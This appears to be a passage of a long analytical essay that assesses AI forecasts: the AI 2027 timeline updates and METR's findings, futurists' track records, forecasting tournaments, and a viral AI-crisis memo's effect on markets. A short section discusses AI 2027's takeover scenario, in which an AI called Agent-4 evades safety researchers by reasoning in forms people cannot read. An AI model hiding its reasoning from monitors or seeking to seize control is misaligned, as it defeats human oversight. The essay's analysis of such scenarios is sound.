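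In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) moved their forecast dates earlier again because AI had improved at long programming tasks faster than they expected. Kokotajlo's forecast also moved because the new model Claude Opus 4.6 impressed him so much that he lowered his estimate of the time horizon an Automated Coder would need from three years to one.

By August, the team had finished a new scenario, *AI 2040: Plan A*, and had a forecasting method that relied less on time horizons. They estimated how many times faster AI makes programmers at the leading companies, subtracted one, and assumed that the remainder keeps doubling. Kokotajlo thought that AI made these programmers twice as fast, that the remainder doubled every five months, and that an Automated Coder would make them 20 times as fast. The remainder would therefore have to grow from 1 to 19, which takes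 a little over four doublings, or about 21 months. This gives May 2028, half a year after his overall median, which also reflected other methods and his own judgement.

### The November surprise

In *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, Rodriguez describes what METR found when it spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data in 2026. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, the feedback loop behind an intelligence explosion.) METR estimated that by October, Anthropic was improving its AI on easily measured tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, though the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. Its best guess was that about 80% of the speed-up came from Anthropic's use of its own AI.

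On November 10, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated that AI was progressing at about 1.7 times its historical rate. This covers progress as a whole, so it isn't directly comparable with the algorithmic figures in the plot table. By their reckoning, the AI-driven speed-up was five months ahead of the scenario. They all now thought a superhuman AI researcher was likely to arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed down. They gave Top-Expert-Dominating AI a 35% to 65% chance of arriving before 2028.

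This result supports the scenario, which is striking because AI's contribution to research had been one of its weakest predictions in February. But it counts against the authors' later forecasts. In August, even the most aggressive version of their model gave a less than 4% chance of a speed-up this large by November. During 2025 they had moved their forecast dates further into the future, and they then found that they had moved them too far.

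The new forecast also relies heavily on one report about one company. Anthropic removed most of the reasoning behind the 80% figure from the public version, so readers have to rely on METR's judgement. Lifland and colleagues tried several ways of extending the trend, which gave dates from February 2027 to mid-2028. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agreed that timelines should be shorter but put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He worried that some people were treating a real possibility as the expected outcome. He adds in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, which makes it less likely that they found one because they were looking for it.

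The strongest evidence against the scenario comes from everyday work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses internal data from OpenAI and Google to argue that AI completes much shorter tasks in real research than benchmarks suggest. Between June and October, the length of tasks that AI could complete with 80% reliability at OpenAI grew far more slowly than the scenario predicted. Naam used little or no data from Anthropic, which had not released comparable figures, while METR studied only Anthropic. Progress may differ between the companies, or AI may be improving quickly at tidy tasks and slowly at messy ones. The second explanation would be a serious problem for the scenario, because running a research programme involves a lot of messy work.

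### "A work of fiction"

Soon after AI 2027 appeared, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus attacked the whole project in *The “AI 2027” Scenario*. He called the scenario, which the US vice president claimed to have read, "a work of fiction, not a work of science." He complained that it introduces each new Agent without any real explanation of how engineers would build it, and that the thriller writing hides these gaps. He supposed that the plot needs eight unlikely things to happen, each with a 5% chance. Multiplying those chances gives about 4 in 100 billion, so he concluded that he was much more likely to be hit by an asteroid.

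Marcus is right that the complete story is very unlikely, and the authors agree. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland said that the broad features were what the team thought most likely, but that the specific details were individually unlikely. However, Marcus's figure depends on treating the eight steps as independent, which he did "for simplicity". If each step had a 70% chance given the earlier ones, the whole sequence would have about a 6% chance.

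His complaint about missing mechanisms is partly fair. AI 2027 describes two breakthroughs behind Agent-3. In one, the AI passes long strings of numbers back to itself instead of thinking in written words, an idea that researchers at Meta had tested in 2024. In the other, an AI uses a lot of computing power to find good answers, and a new AI learns to produce equally good answers with much less. But Agent-4 owes its abilities largely to discoveries that Agent-3 makes, and nobody can explain how a method works before it is discovered.

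In November 2025, Kokotajlo said he now expected AGI around 2030. Marcus responded in *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed*, declaring that AGI was not coming in 2027. He had a good case at the time because progress was running behind the scenario. A year later, Kokotajlo and his coauthors think the scenario's central milestone is likely to arrive in 2027. Marcus could still be right, but he treated one revision of an uncertain forecast as a settled result.

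### An earlier scenario and two bets

Readers had some reason to take Kokotajlo seriously in 2025. In August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT, he wrote a scenario called "What 2026 Looks Like". He anticipated AI that reasons step by step in text, the use of more computing power when answering, sweeping American controls on chip exports, and training runs that cost $100 million. He also got many things wrong. An *AI 2027* co-author has acknowledged that AI propaganda, which features in the earlier scenario, has been less effective than they feared.

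These were good predictions, especially the first two, which concerned methods few people outside the field had heard of. But "What 2026 Looks Like" is only one scenario, and it became famous partly because it did well. If 50 people had written scenarios in 2021, one or two might have looked impressive by luck. *AI 2027* is a better test of Kokotajlo's method because people were paying attention to it before anyone knew how it would turn out.

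The AI Futures Project also invited sceptics to bet. Diego Basch wagered $100 at even odds that no AI would become a superhuman coder by the end of 2028. If events keep to 65% of the scenario's pace, one will arrive about nine months before that deadline and he will lose. When the team accepted the bet, Lifland's median for that milestone was 2030, so by his estimate the team was slightly more likely to lose than to win.

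Jan Kulveit bet that *AI 2027* would prove less accurate than "What 2026 Looks Like". He pays $800 if he is wrong and receives $100 if he is right, so the bet makes sense for him only if he is at least 89% sure. A panel drawn from people such as Mowshowitz and Philip Tetlock, along with the three leading AIs at the time, will decide the bet in April 2028. The judges will have to assess the whole scenario, which makes this bet more informative than most of the others offered. Those mostly depended on whether an intelligence explosion would happen in 2027 or 2028, so winning several of them would be no more impressive than winning one.

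### What the early steps show about the ending

AI 2027 stated in April 2025 that its forecast up to the end of 2026 was much better grounded than the rest. The forecast for the first two years mostly extended straight-line trends in computing power, algorithms and test scores. The forecast for 2027 relied on guesses about how fast AI would improve once it did most of the research, and then about how an AI smarter than any human would behave. Accurate predictions from the trends are only modest evidence that these guesses are good.

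AI 2027's record so far isn't strong evidence even about the speed of AI progress. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* points out that people can agree on how quickly test scores will rise and still disagree on when AGI will arrive, because they disagree about what the tests measure. The speed-up that METR found is more relevant, since it concerns the feedback loop of AI accelerating AI research. But that loop could run into an obstacle, a possibility the blogger Steve Newman raised soon after the scenario was published. He cited Amdahl's law, which says that the slowest part of a process limits the whole. If AI could do 95% of research instantly but the other 5% took as long as ever, research would go only 20 times as fast, short of the 50 times that Agent-4 achieves in the scenario. AI 2027's authors endorsed a reply by the researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who argued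 that an AI better than humans at every research task leaves no slow human part, but accepted that a shortage of computing power for experiments could be very important.

The early record is even weaker evidence about whether AI will turn on people. Suppose a reader in 2025 thought there was a 20% chance that AI would progress about as fast as in the scenario, and a 30% chance that AIs would take over if it did. The chance of both was then 6%. If the events of 2025 and 2026 were twice as likely with fast progress as without it, the reader should raise the chance of fast progress to about 33% and the chance of both to 10%. The 30% should not change, because sales of AI agents and scores on programming tests would look much the same whether or not a later AI was going to take over. The scenario's two endings share every event up to October 2027, so no earlier result can favour one ending just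 by matching the plot.

Other evidence could change the 30%, and AI 2027 names some of it. In the story, safety researchers struggle to catch Agent-4 partly because it no longer thinks in words that people can read. AI 2027 guesses that companies will adopt this kind of reasoning by about April 2027. It adds that if the AIs that first automate AI research still reason mostly in honest English, people will find it much easier to notice when something is wrong, and the story would be "importantly different and more optimistic".

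## Who has forecast AI well: novelists, futurists, online communities or professional forecasters?

*AI 2027* is the work of a few people from one community, and its record covers less than two years. Comparing larger groups over longer periods might show whether people who know singularity stories well also predict AI well. The comparison is difficult, mainly because most people who talk about the future don't write predictions that anyone can score.

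### What makes a forecast scorable

A scorable forecast gives an event, a deadline and a probability. In *Predictions Scorecard*, the roboticist Rodney Brooks tracks predictions he made on January 1, 2018. He labelled each event "by" a certain date, "no earlier than" a certain date, or "not in my lifetime", which he defined as after 2049. Readers can easily check these predictions, but he gave no probabilities, so one he was almost sure of counts as much as one he half believed.

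A Brier score is the squared gap between a probability forecast and the outcome, so lower is better. In July 2025, AI reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The Forecasting Research Institute (2025) reports that specialists had given this a probability of 8.6%, while superforecasters, the people with the best results in forecasting tournaments, had given it 2.3%. The two groups' scores on this question are 0.84 and 0.95, respectively. An uninformed guess of 50% would have scored 0.25.

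Always answering 50% is still a poor policy. If a forecaster gives each of 43 unrelated events a 2.3% chance, about one of them should happen. When one does, the forecaster's average score is roughly 0.02, while someone who always answers 50% averages 0.25. A single surprise therefore proves little, and a fair comparison needs many questions.

Vague predictions are hard to grade, even for an honest grader. Ray Kurzweil predicted that cochlear implants would be "very effective" and "widely used" in 2019. *Dan Luu on futurist predictions* points out that the most common grade for this prediction was "true", yet the average fell between "weakly true" and "cannot decide". Graders probably disagreed about what those phrases meant.

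When predictions come without probabilities, forecasters can also raise their hit rates by being cautious. The programmer Dan Luu reviewed the records of well-known futurists and gives the economist Bryan Caplan a hit rate of 100%, largely because Caplan makes very conservative predictions and bets against other people's bad ones. Luu gives the software engineer Steve Yegge 50% for predictions about where technology was going, but Yegge's predictions might be more useful to someone planning a business.

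Tournaments avoid most of these problems because all participants answer the same precise questions, such as whether a country will enter a recession within a year. *The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap* (2024) objects that real decisions are rarely so clearly defined. Participants can forecast whether AI will pass a named test by 2030, but it is harder to write a precise question about whether the world will have become unpredictable.

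### Three novelists, without their novels

Karnofsky wanted to test people who had thought about future technology but were not famous for being right about it. He explains in *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine* that he chose Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein because he remembered that people call them the "Big Three" of science fiction. The research firm Arb then searched 475 files, covering about a third of their nonfiction and none of their fiction, and had contractors grade the predictions about technology.

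The table covers predictions that looked at least 30 years ahead. "Difficult" ones went beyond the trends of their time or were oddly detailed.

| Author | Correct | Wrong | Ambiguous | Correct, ignoring ambiguous ones | Difficult predictions correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 23 | 29 | 14 | 44% | 10 of 21 |
| Clarke | 129 | 148 | 48 | 47% | 14 of 24 |
| Heinlein | 19 | 41 | 7 | 32% | 1 of 17 |

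In 1964 Asimov expected that by 2014 people would read documents and books on the screens of their phones, and that only unmanned ships would have landed on Mars. He also expected ground vehicles to float a foot or two above the road. Clarke thought in 1949 that robot explorers would be "dotted all over Mars" by about 1983. Heinlein predicted in one place that the common cold would still have no cure, and in another that people would have conquered it.

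Leech (2022) concludes in *Scoring the Big 3's predictive performance* that the writers "weren't great, but weren't terrible either". Karnofsky is more impressed, at least by Asimov. Both judgements depend on how hard the predictions were, which the contractors had to guess decades later. Counting ambiguous cases as misses lowers Asimov's score to 35%, Clarke's to 40% and Heinlein's to 28%.

The nearest comparison is *The Year 2000*, by the professional futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener. According to Open Philanthropy, a panel of eight experts graded the book's 100 technology predictions and found about 45% of them accurate. The questions were different, but the similar rate suggests that writing fiction for a living made little difference to accuracy. Arb's project didn't grade the stories themselves, so it can't show whether they were good guides.

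Kahn and Wiener also illustrate the harm of overconfidence. One reviewer took them to be 90% to 95% sure of their predictions. At 90% confidence and 45% accuracy, their average Brier score would be 0.45, much worse than the 0.25 that anyone can get by answering 50% every time. Karnofsky rightly replies that people can be badly overconfident and still have interesting ideas about the future, but a reader who believes the stated confidence will be misled.

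### Vinge's window and Kurzweil's grades

Vinge predicted greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years, but that deadline passed in 2023 without it. His wider window of 2005 to 2030 is still open, and the AI Futures Project's latest forecast suggests it may yet prove right.

If so, he will have done better than many specialists. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reproduces a poll from a 2006 conference that many prominent AI researchers attended. Of the 123 people polled, 41% thought machines would need more than 50 years to simulate every aspect of human intelligence, and another 41% said they never would.

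Kurzweil has made far more predictions, and people have graded them very differently. *Assessing Kurzweil* reports volunteers' assessments of his forecasts for 2009, and a later group assessed his forecasts for 2019.

| Predictions | Who graded them | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 147 predictions | Kurzweil | 86% correct |
| 172 predictions for 2009 | Nine volunteers | 42% of grades were "true" or "weakly true" |
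| The same predictions | Volunteers from the website Youtopia | 30% of grades were "true" or "weakly true" |
| A list on Wikipedia | Luu | 7% correct |
| 105 predictions for 2019 | 34 volunteers | 52% of grades were "false" |

Karnofsky rates this record between "mediocre" and "fine". He counts a weakly true prediction as a success, whereas Luu argues that a prediction is either true as written or false. Luu also objects to adding up all the votes, because the volunteers did not all grade the same predictions.

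*Dan Luu on futurist predictions* tests how much the grading method affects the results for 2019. If "true" requires an average grade very close to the top, 3 of the 105 predictions pass. If "true" only has to be the most common grade, 14 pass. Both results are far below 86%. A few eccentric graders can make a prediction fail under the first rule, and the second doesn't account for how much the graders disagreed.

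Luu's most useful contribution is explaining why Kurzweil's forecasts were wrong. In 2001 Kurzweil predicted that within ten years, life expectancy would be rising by more than a year every year. He assumed that it was already rising by "almost a half a year" annually and that the gain would accelerate, but the real figure was about 0.2 years in the United States and 0.3 worldwide. Luu finds that Kurzweil rounds numbers up and extrapolates trends in much of his work.

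Kurzweil's predictions were worse in some fields than in others. A commenter on *Assessing Kurzweil* observed in 2020 that he had overestimated changes in hardware and biology, but that several of his software predictions, such as live captioning and everyday machine translation, had recently come true. His forecast of human-level AI by 2029 is also about software, so his failures on medicine are a weak reason to dismiss it.

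### Do people choose convenient dates?

Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI*, used 55 predictions of human-level AI to test the popular joke that AI enthusiasts always expect the technology just in time to save them from dying. They estimated when each person would die and compared that year with the date the person gave for AI. Only 12 of the dates (22%) fell within five years of the expected death.

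The test is strong evidence against the joke, but not against every version of the suspicion behind it. For example, a 30-year-old who expects AI to arrive when they are 50 would have decades to enjoy it, but that forecast falls well outside the five-year band. Armstrong and Sotala did find some support for a different complaint, that AI is always about 20 years away. Roughly a third of the forecasts they examined gave dates 16 to 25 years ahead. Someone who gives such a date sounds relevant and is unlikely to face the consequences soon.

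Armstrong and Sotala also reported that experts' predicted dates looked just like everyone else's, but this result came from a mistake. Grace noticed in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* (2016) that their data had no column for expertise. They had apparently used a column that recorded how people arrived at a date, so Kurzweil and I. J. Good each appeared among both the experts and the non-experts. Armstrong then sorted the predictions again.

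| Group | Expected AI in 10 to 25 years | Expected it in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers working on artificial general intelligence | 54% | 8% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Everyone else | 13% | 50% |

The data are sparse, but people who had chosen to work on human-level AI clearly expected it sooner than other AI researchers. Müller and Bostrom also found a gap, though a smaller one, in 2012 and 2013, when they asked about AI that could do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. The median attendee at two conferences on artificial general intelligence gave it a 50% chance by 2040, compared with 2050 for the median among the most-cited AI authors.

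### Superforecasters against specialists

Between June and October 2022, generalists and specialists competed in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), making predictions about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. The 169 participants, about half of them superforecasters, could win rewards for accuracy and for giving reasons that improved other people's forecasts. According to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, they stopped updating their forecasts on October 31, a month before ChatGPT came out.

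The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that superforecasters and specialists were about equally accurate overall on the 38 short-term questions resolved by mid-2025. Both groups underestimated AI progress, and the superforecasters did so by more. Language models did much better than either group expected on tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading, according to the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* tournament review.

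According to Longterm Wiki, superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7% to the AI outcomes that occurred, and specialists had given 24.6%. Someone who gave every AI milestone 100% would score perfectly on this measure, so it shows the direction of each group's error better than it shows the group's skill.

Superforecasters may have been outside the conditions in which they excel. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* cites a 2015 study in which they distinguished events that would happen from those that wouldn't as reliably 300 days ahead as ordinary forecasters did 60 days ahead. But the XPT questions ran for up to three years. AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* notes that the best forecasters spent more time updating their estimates, and in the XPT they could not update after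 October 2022. Their usual caution about dramatic change probably hurt them too, though it serves people well on questions about elections and borders, where the status quo tends to last.

### Eighteen months that surprised almost everyone

More recent forecasts erred in the same direction. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compared several groups' predictions with what happened over 18 months. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress most. AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd included his own forecasts, some of which he had made for a panel that also surveys experts and superforecasters.

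| Measure | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030 | 40% at the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
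| Length of tasks that AI completes 80% of the time | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | 3 hours in April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |

Todd was more optimistic about FrontierMath than most of the panel, but still expected AI to take more than three years longer than it did. He made two mistakes that others probably shared. AI progress had sped up in 2024, but he often set his forecasts halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also underestimated gains at low test scores. If each doubling of a score takes about the same effort, going from 2% to 4% is as big a step as going from 10% to 20%, though it looks much smaller on a chart.

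The largest error was in mathematics. In December 2024, more than 1,000 published AI researchers answered a survey about when AI would solve an unsolved problem of the kind that carries a Millennium Prize. Their median answer was about 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI published an AI's solution to one. Todd himself had put the chance of AI solving such a problem by December 2027 at 7%. In July 2025, Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, had predicted such a breakthrough. Gary Marcus had dismissed the prediction as "pure fantasy".

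Todd suggests that anyone who took a company leader's "six months" to mean six to 18 months would have done pretty well. That assessment is generous, because the actual wait can be three times as long as the leader said. An error of that size hardly matters when the wait is short, but it would turn a promised five years into fifteen.

The results in the table also overlap, because one wrong guess about whether the faster trend would continue could have made most of the forecasts wrong. The groups that expected little change were right about some things. Most forecasters, including Todd, expected that AI would not yet have large effects on economic growth or employment, and it hasn't.

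### Metaculus and LessWrong

Metaculus is a website that combines the probabilities people post on precise questions. Combining forecasts generally helps a great deal. *The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap* describes tournaments in which the combined forecasts of superforecasters scored 0.146 and those of ordinary forecasters scored 0.195. Karnofsky mentions a 2021 analysis of long-range forecasts on Metaculus and a similar site, but he could not tell whether those forecasts had performed well.

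LessWrong is harder to assess because its users have published thousands of separate opinions about AI rather than a single forecast. An admirer and a critic could each pick ten to support their view, and Daniel Kokotajlo's 2021 scenario is an obvious choice for the admirer. In a reply to *Whose track record of AI predictions would you like to see*, on the Effective Altruism Forum, a commenter asks for a large random sample with the exact wording of each statement, which would be much fairer than comparing well-known individuals.

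Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* credits the "extending-lines-on-graphs community" with expecting AI to beat the best human forecasters in 2026 or 2027. In September 2026 an AI won the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal contest with hundreds of entrants, and other AIs came second and fifth. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) found that a team of ten Metaculus professionals still finished very slightly ahead of a team of the ten best AI forecasters, but the gap was well within what chance could produce. Four of the professionals beat every AI.

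The prediction looks about right. However, Scott Alexander, who writes the blog, helped to write *AI 2027* and belongs to the community he is praising, so he is more likely than an outsider to remember its successes.

### Stories, trend lines or a lucky lean?

People who took singularity stories seriously seem to have been less surprised than most by AI progress in 2025 and 2026. The stories might have helped by making them consider rapid progress when others thought it absurd. But there is little sign that the stories helped them predict how it would happen. In Müller and Bostrom's survey, 46% of the people from the conferences on artificial general intelligence expected whole brain emulation, the copying of a human brain into a computer, to be among the main contributors to human-level AI, while none of the most-cited AI authors did. Uploaded minds are common in singularity fiction, but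 they played no part in the systems that now solve mathematical problems.

Following technical trends explains the successes better. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) noted that individual breakthroughs are unpredictable, but that progress over many years has been remarkably regular in fields such as computer hardware, solar energy and genomics. Someone could extrapolate those trends without having read any Vinge. Stories may still have mattered by persuading people that the trends were worth extrapolating.

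Someone who habitually expects fast progress would also have forecast well recently, with or without skill. A forecaster could have announced every year since 1960 that human-level AI would arrive within 20 years. If it arrives in 2028, the 48 announcements up to 2007 were wrong and the 19 from 2008 to 2026 were right. Anyone who checked only the last 19 would find a perfect record. Real enthusiasts have a similar history. Good, for example, expected an ultraintelligent machine by 2000.

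One way to tell skill from a bias toward expecting fast or slow progress is to check whether forecasters were right about both what would be slow and what would be fast. Todd was, to some extent, because he expected very capable AI and an economy that carried on much as before. *AI 2027* also wasn't biased in the same direction on everything. Its timetable ran ahead of events overall, but it had the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning around $65 billion. Still, in early 2025 nobody could be sure which trend would continue, and it was easier to choose the right one if you were already inclined to expect fast progress. The accurate forecasts probably came mostly from following trends and partly from that inclination.

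### Good forecasts of capability and untested forecasts of catastrophe

None of these results shows who is right about the risk of disaster. In the XPT, the median specialist gave AI a 3% chance of causing human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave it 0.38%. The organisers hoped months of discussion would bring the two groups' estimates closer together, but Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* reports that in most risk categories it did not.

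Scoring can't do much to resolve this disagreement, because the forecasts can be scored only if humanity survives to 2100. In that case, the specialists' Brier score on the question will be 0.0009 and the superforecasters' about 0.00001, a difference too small to mean anything.

If the superforecasters' low estimate depended partly on expecting slow progress, they should raise it now that progress has been fast. How much they should raise it depends on how dangerous they think very capable AI would be, and questions about test scores or revenue don't measure that. People who expect AI sooner also tend to expect more extreme results. On average, people from the conferences on artificial general intelligence gave a 24% chance that human-level AI would be extremely bad for humanity and a 28% chance that it would be extremely good. The most-cited authors gave 8% and 20%.

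People who agree about the technology can still disagree widely about its economic effects. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) surveyed economists, AI company staff, policy researchers, superforecasters and the public, asking for predictions both overall and under slow, moderate and rapid AI progress. Most of the experts' disagreement about the long-run economy came from different views of what highly capable AI would do, rather than how soon it would arrive. The earliest of these forecasts are for 2030.

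## Can a story about AI help to bring about what it describes?

In 1948 the sociologist Robert Merton introduced the term "self-fulfilling prophecy" for a prediction that helps to cause what it predicts. One of his examples was a rumour that a healthy bank is about to fail. The rumour makes customers withdraw their money, and since no bank keeps all its deposits in cash, the withdrawals make the bank fail. A forecast that AI will ruin a particular company could have a similar effect, because the company's lenders and customers can read it and act on it, but a forecast of an AI's score on a mathematics test has almost no effect on the score.

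A self-defeating prediction makes the outcome it predicts less likely. In the 1990s, engineers warned that many computers would misread the year 2000. Companies and governments spent heavily on repairs, and little went wrong. People still disagree about whether the repairs prevented a disaster or the danger was always small, a common problem with warnings that seem to have worked.

A story about AI can be self-fulfilling only if it changes how people act and those actions make what it describes more likely. Many stories about AI have frightened people, but fear alone doesn't meet either condition.

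### A memo from June 2028

On Sunday, February 22, 2026, the investment research firm Citrini Research published *The Consequences of Abundant Intelligence* (2026), a 7,000-word memo dated June 30, 2028. The memo, better known as "The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis", is written as a look back at an economic collapse caused by AI. In it, American unemployment has reached 10.2%, and the S&P 500 is 38% below its October 2026 peak. Citrini calls the memo "a scenario, not a prediction" in its second sentence.

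The trouble starts when AI makes programming so cheap that companies can build their own versions of software they used to rent, so they demand discounts from their suppliers. The suppliers lose revenue, cut staff and spend the savings on AI. Their customers are cutting staff too, so they need fewer software licences. Next, AI shopping agents compare every price and avoid card companies' fees. A product manager who earned $180,000 a year ends up driving for Uber for $45,000.

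In the memo, as well-paid workers spend less, companies that sell to consumers buy more AI to protect their profits, and the cycle repeats. Companies can keep spending more on AI during a slump because they spend less on employees. A company that once spent $100 million on employees and $5 million on AI now spends $70 million and $20 million, so its AI budget has quadrupled while its total costs have fallen. By mid-2027 the economy is in recession and loans to software companies are starting to go bad. By November the trouble has spread to the life insurers that hold many of those loans. The memo ends with doubts about the $13 trillion mortgage market, because banks made those loans to people whose professional jobs were secure at the time.

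Citrini's memo named real companies throughout and included invented headlines from Bloomberg, Reuters and the *Financial Times*, so it looked very much like what investors read every morning. According to Mint, the post on X had more than 8.2 million views within about two days. *Will AI Doom Us All?* (McLean, 2026) put the figure at 10 million by Thursday.

### The fall on Monday

On Monday the S&P 500 fell 1.0%, the Nasdaq 1.1% and the Dow Jones 1.7%, or 821 points. McLean reports that about $700 billion of value disappeared, almost all of it in the first hour of trading. An investment fund that holds software shares lost 4.8%.

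Many people blamed the memo. Semafor's *Viral AI thought experiment drives tech sell-off* (2026) said the scenario had "dragged the Dow down", though it mentioned uncertainty about tariffs too. The Supreme Court had struck down many of President Trump's tariffs on the Friday, and he had announced new 15% tariffs on the Saturday. Choe's *Stocks drop after Trump ramps up new tariffs* (2026), for the Associated Press, put the tariffs first and fears about AI second, and did not mention the memo.

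The falls in individual shares had several different causes.

| Company | Change on Monday | Role in the memo | Other news |
|---|---|---|---|
| American Express | −7.2% | The payment company that suffers most | Tariffs, and tension between the US and Iran |
| Blue Owl Capital | −3.4% | Lends to a software company that defaults | Had already lost over a quarter of its value in 2026 |
| IBM | −13.1% | None | Anthropic had announced new coding tools |
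| CrowdStrike | −9.8% | None | Anthropic had released a tool that finds security flaws |
| United Airlines | −5.2% | None | A snowstorm had grounded thousands of flights |
| Novo Nordisk | −16.4% | None | A drug trial had disappointed |

IBM had the most dramatic fall of any large technology company, its worst day since the dot-com crash of 2000. *With his tariff plan in tatters* (Edwards, 2026) included it among software losses attributed largely to the memo. But Trading Economics' *Wall Street Slumps on AI Angst and Tariff Turmoil* linked it to Anthropic's new tools. That explanation is more plausible because IBM isn't in the story.

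The evidence for the memo's influence is stronger for American Express. Tariffs should hurt importers more than card companies, yet American Express fell about seven times as much as the S&P 500. McLean adds that Mastercard, DoorDash and Blackstone, which have little in common except that the memo names them, also fell much more than the market. A careful test would compare each named company with a similar one that Citrini left out. That test would still be flawed, because Citrini presumably chose companies that investors already thought AI might hurt.

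The timing doesn't show what caused the fall either. Sosnick (2026), in *Mr. Market's Malign Mood*, was surprised that the S&P 500 opened roughly level and briefly rose before fears about AI hit software shares. Both the memo and the new tariffs had been public since the weekend, so neither explains why the fall didn't begin at the opening.

The memo probably moved some of the shares it named, but nobody can say how much of the wider market's fall it caused. The *Financial Times*, which Edwards quotes, was similarly cautious, writing that we are now at a point where blog posts cause big moves in shares, "or at least where people think that they do".

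### Martians and nervous investors

The economist Paul Krugman thought the memo "may have played a role". In *When Extraterrestrials Attacked the Stock Market*, he compares it to Orson Welles's 1938 radio play of *The War of the Worlds*, which presented a Martian invasion as live news. He points out that neither contained new facts. He thinks both audiences were already anxious, in 1938 because of the Depression and the threat of war, and in 2026 because of tariffs and a possible attack on Iran.

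Krugman repeats the familiar account that thousands of Americans panicked at the War of the Worlds broadcast, but the media historians Jefferson Pooley and Michael Socolow have argued that newspapers greatly exaggerated the panic. By their account, few people were listening, and most of those who were understood that it was a play. People may be too ready to believe that a radio play fooled a nation, or that a blog post wiped out $700 billion, because both make very good stories.

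Investors' nervousness also makes the memo's effect harder to define. The software fund was already far below its September peak when Citrini published the memo. If investors were looking for a reason to sell, another article might have had the same effect a week later, and the memo would have affected the timing of the fall more than its size.

### "An interesting piece of science fiction"

Pierre Yared, the acting chair of the White House Council of Economic Advisers, called the memo "an interesting piece of science fiction" and added that he liked science fiction (Claims Journal, 2026). He argued that the memo broke the basic rules of economic accounting by describing a world where AI succeeds but spending collapses. Everything an economy produces is also somebody's income, which somebody can spend. So in his view, AI can either increase production, income and spending together, or fail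 to deliver on its promise.

The accounting doesn't show whether there will be a boom or a recession, because production, income and spending match in both. If the owners of AI companies saved most of their new income while everyone else cut back, all three could fall together.

Krugman's objection is stronger. If AI makes some things much cheaper, people who keep their jobs can afford more, and their extra spending should make up for what others have lost. He could not think of a case in which new technology caused an economic crisis by disrupting industries. He allowed one exception, in which the losers might have large debts and have to cut their spending by more than the winners increased theirs, but he saw no evidence for this. The second half of the memo, about software loans and mortgages, describes that exception in detail without showing that it is likely.

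Another critic, Frank Flight of the trading firm Citadel Securities, noted in a rebuttal that job advertisements for software engineers had recently risen (Fortune, 2026). The Kent Clark Center's *A New Kind of AI Worry* polled a panel of finance experts on a related claim, that an AI boom in services would substantially lower the share prices of companies with many white-collar staff, and found them unconvinced.

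### Could the memo have caused the slump it described?

Merton's bank was sound until the rumour started. The memo could likewise do damage if enough people acted on it, even if its economics were wrong.

Falling share prices are one way this could happen, because people who feel poorer spend less. Edwards reports a Goldman Sachs estimate that a 10% fall in shares, if it lasted until the middle of 2026, would reduce that year's economic growth by about half a percentage point. In proportion, a 1% fall would reduce growth by 0.05 points, or about $15 billion in an economy of $31 trillion. But the fall would have to last for months, and the Nasdaq rose 1.1% on Tuesday, regaining about what it had lost, partly because Anthropic said it planned to form partnerships with existing businesses.

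The effect on a single company could be much more serious. Axios' *AI "hot takes" are becoming a market risk* (2026) warned companies that one widely read essay can cut billions from their value. Suppose a software company has loyal customers but must refinance a large loan next year. If lenders have read that such companies are doomed, they may refuse or charge far more, and the company could fail without losing a customer to AI. The memo describes another possibility, in which boards react to a collapsing share price by replacing staff with AI. Either would be a true self-fulfilling prophecy, but there is no evidence yet that the memo led any lender or board to act this way.

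The memo could also help to prevent what it describes. Salman Ahmed of the investment company Fidelity International expected politicians to protect workers if unemployment rose, since "politicians are not stupid people". Alap Shah, the AI entrepreneur who suggested the idea for the memo, used the attention to call for a tax on windfall gains from AI to cushion job losses.

So far neither seems to have happened. AI had not had a large effect on employment by autumn 2026, according to Benjamin Todd's review of forecasts. That doesn't refute the memo, whose recession starts in 2027.

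### Readers in Washington

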